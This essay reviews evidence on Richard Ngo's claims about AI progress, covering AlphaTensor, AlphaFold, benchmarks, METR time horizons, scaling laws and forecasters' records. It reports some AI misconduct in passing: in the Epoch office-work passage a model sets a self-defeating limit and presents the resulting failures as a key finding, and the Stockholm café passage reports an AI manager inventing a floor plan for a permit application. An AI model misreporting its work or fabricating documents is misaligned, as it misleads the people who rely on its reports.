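DeepMind's AlphaTensor was a more specialised system. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices (square grids of numbers) usually takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as four 2 × 2 blocks and using his method twice takes 49 multiplications instead of 64. In *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for methods with fewer multiplications into a single-player game, which AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, learned to play. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the product. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce every number to zero in as few moves as possible.

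AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. The method can be nested, so the saving grows with the size of the matrices. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, six levels of nesting cut the multiplications by 22 per cent. This method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also improved on known methods for ordinary numbers at some other sizes, and the researchers tuned it to find methods that ran 10 to 20 per cent faster on particular chips. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models write and revise programs, found a 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve also worked on many other problems and needed less specialised design than AlphaTensor.

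AlphaFold 2 had the largest practical effect of Ngo's science examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the protein's sequence and related sequences in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The network uses many such clues to estimate how each pair of positions relates, converts these estimates into coordinates, and feeds the result back through the network to refine it.

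AlphaFold competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest that biologists had run since 1994. Teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. *Highly Accurate Protein Structure Prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the backbone of the chain, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best team. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. CASP14 is the best-designed test behind any of Ngo's examples, because outsiders chose both the goal and the proteins. AlphaFold 3 extended the method in 2024 to proteins bound to DNA, drugs and other molecules. Neither system can establish whether a drug is safe, which still requires trials in people.

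### Is it hard to name tasks that AI cannot do?

Ngo's claim went beyond the evidence in 2023, when GPT-4 could manage only short software tasks. The evidence is much stronger now. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's newest public model "almost" AGI, and found its remaining gaps hard to describe because they were no longer simple errors. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses well-specified tasks written by experienced people in 44 occupations. Wiblin reports that graders preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 per cent of the time. However, the graders were AI models, and human judges might have favoured Claude less often.

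Models do less well when asked to do a whole job. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Wiblin, the model starts with $500, and a good human player should be able to finish with more than $60,000. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about $15,500. A year before Wiblin's July survey, models were finishing with around $1,000, so progress has been rapid, though from a low base. The best strategies involve bullying suppliers over prices, and some newer models score lower because their training discourages cutthroat tactics.

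Andon Labs has also put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that can't cook them and invented a floor plan for a permit application. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days in November 2026, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Many cafés that people open fail too, so the losses alone are weaker evidence of how well Mona manages than its strange orders are.

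Office work gives better evidence because it can be compared with a human standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research group, and marked it as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, and reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could already do it acceptably. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of the six met the employee standard.

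METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In August, Planned Obsolescence considered it clearly out of reach for an AI to organise a 100-guest wedding from start to finish.

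It is now hard to name a short, well-specified computer task that the best models can't do if a program can check the result. There are still many jobs they can't do reliably, and the hard part tends to be judgment over a long period when nobody can quickly tell a good decision from a bad one. Developers can use automatic checks to train a model, and the model can use them to correct its own work. Redwood's researcher thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than general skill at acting as an agent. Wiblin is less sure, because no existing test can show whether the gap in performance between tidy and messy tasks is growing or shrinking.

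### Why solved benchmarks hide progress

Ngo was right that researchers struggle to track progress when models quickly solve their benchmarks. If one model fails on 2 per cent of questions and a better one on 0.5 per cent, the expected difference on a 100-question test is only one and a half answers, which luck can easily hide. Faulty questions make this worse. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of 57 subjects, contained errors. Near the top of such a test, a higher score may partly reflect agreement with wrong answer keys.

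A solved benchmark is also useless for forecasting. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can predict how models from 2027 or 2035 will score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has built those tests yet. Time horizons avoid this problem by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but they still need tasks that the best models fail. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number lasting eight hours or longer, to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Within weeks there were again too few long tasks for a precise estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

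Harder tasks are expensive because several experts must be paid to spend a week on each one, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in METR's November set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the earlier results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The trend is more trustworthy than any single figure, because the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, whereas a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

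Equal steps on the scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

There is more disagreement about how well the scale applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Faisal, his estimates were 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Earlier in the year, Redwood's researcher had estimated the gap between METR's tasks and AI companies'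 internal work at only two or three times. The two comparisons use different success rates and different models, and Naam's depends on an extrapolation, so they can't be used to tell how fast the gap is growing. But in both, a model's horizon on METR's tasks overstates the length of ordinary work it can take on.

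## Whether scale explains the progress, and who foresaw it

Ngo attributed this progress to scale. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers train the same model design at many sizes and measure each one's error.

### Scaling laws and the growth of compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When a model had enough data and training, its error L depended on its number of parameters N in a simple way:

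L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Researchers call a measured formula like this a scaling law. Doubling N multiplies the error by about 0.95. The error also fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, provided the researchers divided it sensibly between model size and data. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the error of one with 48 narrower layers.

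Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes the number of training tokens, D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. If D stays the same, adding parameters shrinks only the second term. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann's team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. They worked out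 how to divide compute between parameters and data through experiments, without a theory of why networks learn, so this improvement fits Ngo's claim that deeper understanding did not drive the progress.

Image models also improve as they get larger. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, described Parti, a Google model that represents a picture as 1,024 tokens and predicts them one by one, as a language model predicts words. They trained versions with 350 million, 750 million, 3 billion and 20 billion parameters, and reported that the pictures consistently looked better and matched the prompt more closely as the model grew. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of size, because they trained the text-reading part of the largest version separately beforehand, which they had found slightly helped the 3-billion-parameter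 version.

Developers took advantage of these trends. Sevilla and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that the training compute of milestone systems doubled every 17 to 29 months before deep learning and every 4 to 9 months afterwards. Over ten years, doubling every six months multiplies compute about a million times, but doubling every nine months multiplies it only about 10,000 times, and every four months about a billion times. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) puts growth at 4.4 times a year since 2010, or about 2.7 million times over a decade, so Ngo's figure of millions is sound. For the leading language models, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth at five times a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. Most of the increase came from spending more money, since chips that doubled in performance every two years would have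 provided only a 32-fold increase in a decade.

According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula, using 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute halves a model's error, which is like raising the probability it gives to the right next token from 0.25 to 0.5. The formula doesn't predict whether a model with half the error can write a working program or pass a bar exam. Someone could therefore have known the scaling laws in 2020 and still been surprised by what language models could do in 2023.

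### How much came from better algorithms and data

Nobody has trained the networks of 2014 with the budgets of 2023, so researchers have to estimate how much of the progress came from better algorithms. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to results from 231 models, assuming that each parameter and token becomes more useful every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

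Algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while actual compute grew about a millionfold. Because the two gains multiply, they can be compared in doublings. Algorithms provided about 14 doublings and compute about 20, or nearly 60 per cent of the total. A second method, which compared pairs of models and averaged each factor's contribution, put scale's share of the improvement at 60 to 95 per cent and that of algorithms at 5 to 40 per cent.

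So scale did contribute more than algorithms in language, though algorithms still mattered a great deal. The split was more even in image recognition, where an earlier study that Ho and colleagues summarise attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the gains to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to data.

These estimates share a weakness, because compute and algorithms improved at the same time and their effects are hard to separate statistically. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments instead. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, far below 22,000.

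They then compared the transformer with an LSTM, a recurrent network that many language researchers used before it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The advantage grew with scale, and by extrapolation it would reach a factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets. Chinchilla's better division of compute between model size and data adds a factor of 3.7. Counted in doublings, these two changes make up 88 per cent of an estimated total gain of 3,360 times.

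If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it is misleading to ask how much of the progress came from scale and how much from algorithms. The transformer was a new algorithm, but most of its benefit appeared only when developers used far more compute. This supports Ngo's view that people scaled up a few simple algorithms, perhaps better than the percentages do. It also means that the same compute would have produced much less progress without the transformer.

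The transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, though, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the results have to be extrapolated across about five more powers of ten in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With fixed compute budgets, they might have looked for different algorithms.

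Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to algorithms came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model design and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. Newer text improved the models as much as 12 times more compute would have, and newer designs as much as 3.7 times more. Patel and Han warn against concluding that the designs mattered little. Many design changes prevented training from breaking down at large scale, which an experiment with small models can't detect. Small models may also benefit more from carefully chosen text, because they have less room to store anything else.

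### Reasoning models and paid-for training data

Scaling took a different form after Ngo wrote. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that this improved results on several mathematics and science benchmarks about as much as a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute would have, although the extra training probably added less than 20 per cent to the training compute. The tenfold figure is very rough, and anything from 1 to 100 times is plausible. About half the gain came from the new training and half from letting the model write much more before it answers. Writing more is also a kind of scaling, but it uses extra compute for every answer.

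Developers then scaled up the reinforcement learning too. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, so 18 months of gains came from this later stage of training. This stage requires problems whose answers a program or an expert can check, and companies now pay specialists to write them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these practice environments. Too little information is public to work out how much progress this spending has produced.

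Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, divides the history differently from Ngo. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. On this view, most of the decade Ngo described came before the age of scaling. But compute was already doubling every few months in those years. Both descriptions can be true if researchers were trying many designs while their budgets grew, and settled on the transformer because it made the best use of the money.

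### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of benchmark scores give good support to Ngo's claim that most experts failed to anticipate the pace of progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted future scores. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by 2025. Minerva almost reached the 2025 figure in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had forecast. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress.

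The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares later results with predictions that 169 people made in 2022. Some were experts in a relevant subject, and the others were superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. Across three language model benchmarks and the mathematical olympiad, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The experts put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 2.3 per cent.

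These misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If the results were independent, someone who gave each a 25 per cent chance would expect all four to happen only once in 256 tries. Since they were linked, they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to capture more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

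Surveys of AI researchers suggest that many had no firm view to begin with. Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in 2023. But in 2023 Grace's team also asked when machines could do every occupation, and the 50 per cent date was 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap must come largely from the wording.

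Company leaders, by contrast, have overestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of all code within three to six months. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* lists this among his projections that fell short. The same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is sceptical of that forecast. The date has almost arrived. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis meets the standard in mathematics, but the best models still do worse than an ordinary employee on Epoch's office work.

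Whether people underestimated AI therefore depends on the group and the question. Academics and professional forecasters underestimated AI's test scores, while people who run AI companies, who have a commercial reason to expect a lot, expected AI to take over real work too soon and so expected too much of 2025.

### Ngo's own predictions

Ngo set up a test of his own views in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI recognises objects and answers trivia questions, a one-hour AGI handles exams and most white-collar tasks, and a one-month AGI can found a company or write an operating system. He thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs. He also admitted a selection effect,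 since he had come up with the framework two years earlier and wouldn't have published it if he had changed his mind.

He then listed what he thought neural networks would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025. Some of these predictions were too optimistic. He expected coherent five-minute films, but even a four-minute video with a simple plot was not clearly possible in August 2026. He also expected AI to beat any person at any computer task an office worker can do in ten minutes. By Naam's estimates, models in 2026 still failed on a fifth of real tasks about that long. His prediction that AI would design, code and distribute simple apps was more accurate, since coding agents became useful in late 2025. Other predictions, such as that AI would beat most peer reviewers or write better business plans than anyone, have no agreed test.

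Ngo also predicted that the best people would still carry out plans over several days more robustly than AI and be better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems, although AI would have proved at least one. This described the end of 2025 well, but an OpenAI model made the part about theorems out of date within five months by settling the unit distance problem.

Ngo made a more exact forecast in the comments under the post, where Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, asked how long it would take to reach agents that could work coherently for several days. Ngo guessed six or seven years, with this working time growing tenfold every 18 months, or doubling about every 5.4 months. Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate, because AI would speed up AI research. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and every 3.6 months more recently.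 Ngo's rate was close to the average for the whole period, and Kokotajlo correctly predicted that growth would accelerate.

However, Ngo set a much higher standard than METR does. A t-AGI has to beat most experts at most kinds of work, while METR's standard is succeeding half the time on software tasks. One commenter objected that the content of a long task matters more than its length. He or she predicted that AI would soon summarise a 10,000-page book, but that a month of original research on a new laser sensor would need new algorithms. Redwood's experiment supports this objection, because agents did months of checkable programming but only days of work that relied on good ideas. The proofs of 2026 are evidence against it, at least in mathematics.

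### From the pace of progress to its dangers

Ngo's last claim links forecasting to existential risk, and some people certainly fit it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that he thought human-level AI was about as likely as not by 2028, and named AI as his top risk for the century. Kokotajlo went on to lead *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. Patel describes Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, as one of the first to see the scaling of language models coming. In 2022, Branwen published a story about an AI taking over the world.

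But others who foresaw fast progress were hopeful. Since the 1990s, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, almost the same date as Legg's, and he expects it to cure diseases and extend human life. Amodei helped write the 2020 scaling law paper and later *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how much good AI could do, although he also warns of its dangers. We can't work out what share of early forecasters were worried, because no complete list of them exists. Someone who feared AGI in 2010 had a strong reason to estimate when it would arrive, while most researchers who didn't fear it never published a date. Worried people would therefore be overrepresented among successful forecasters even if worrying didn't improve their forecasts.

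The 2022 tournament allows a more direct check, because the same people predicted short-term results and long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and beliefs about existential risk. But many of those questions were about subjects like climate technology and nuclear weapons, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone understands AI. On the AI questions alone, the experts did better than the superforecasters, and they were also more worried. The tournament's original report gives their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. This fits Ngo's claim, but it is weak evidence because the two groups differ in many other ways.

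A forecaster's good record on the pace of AI progress should affect one part of an estimate of danger. Suppose the risk from AGI in the next 20 years is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Someone who listens to the successful forecasters might raise the chance of arrival from 20 to 80 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the risk rises from 1 to 4 per cent, which is a large change. Faster progress could also raise the chance of catastrophe by leaving less time for safety work. But Legg and Kurzweil roughly agree on the chance of arrival and disagree about the chance of catastrophe, and their forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't settle that disagreement.

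Forecasts of how AI systems behave would be more relevant to that disagreement than forecasts of what they can do. Steinhardt's contest included one such question, about how well image classifiers resist small changes designed to fool them. It was the contest's only benchmark where progress was slower than the forecasters expected.
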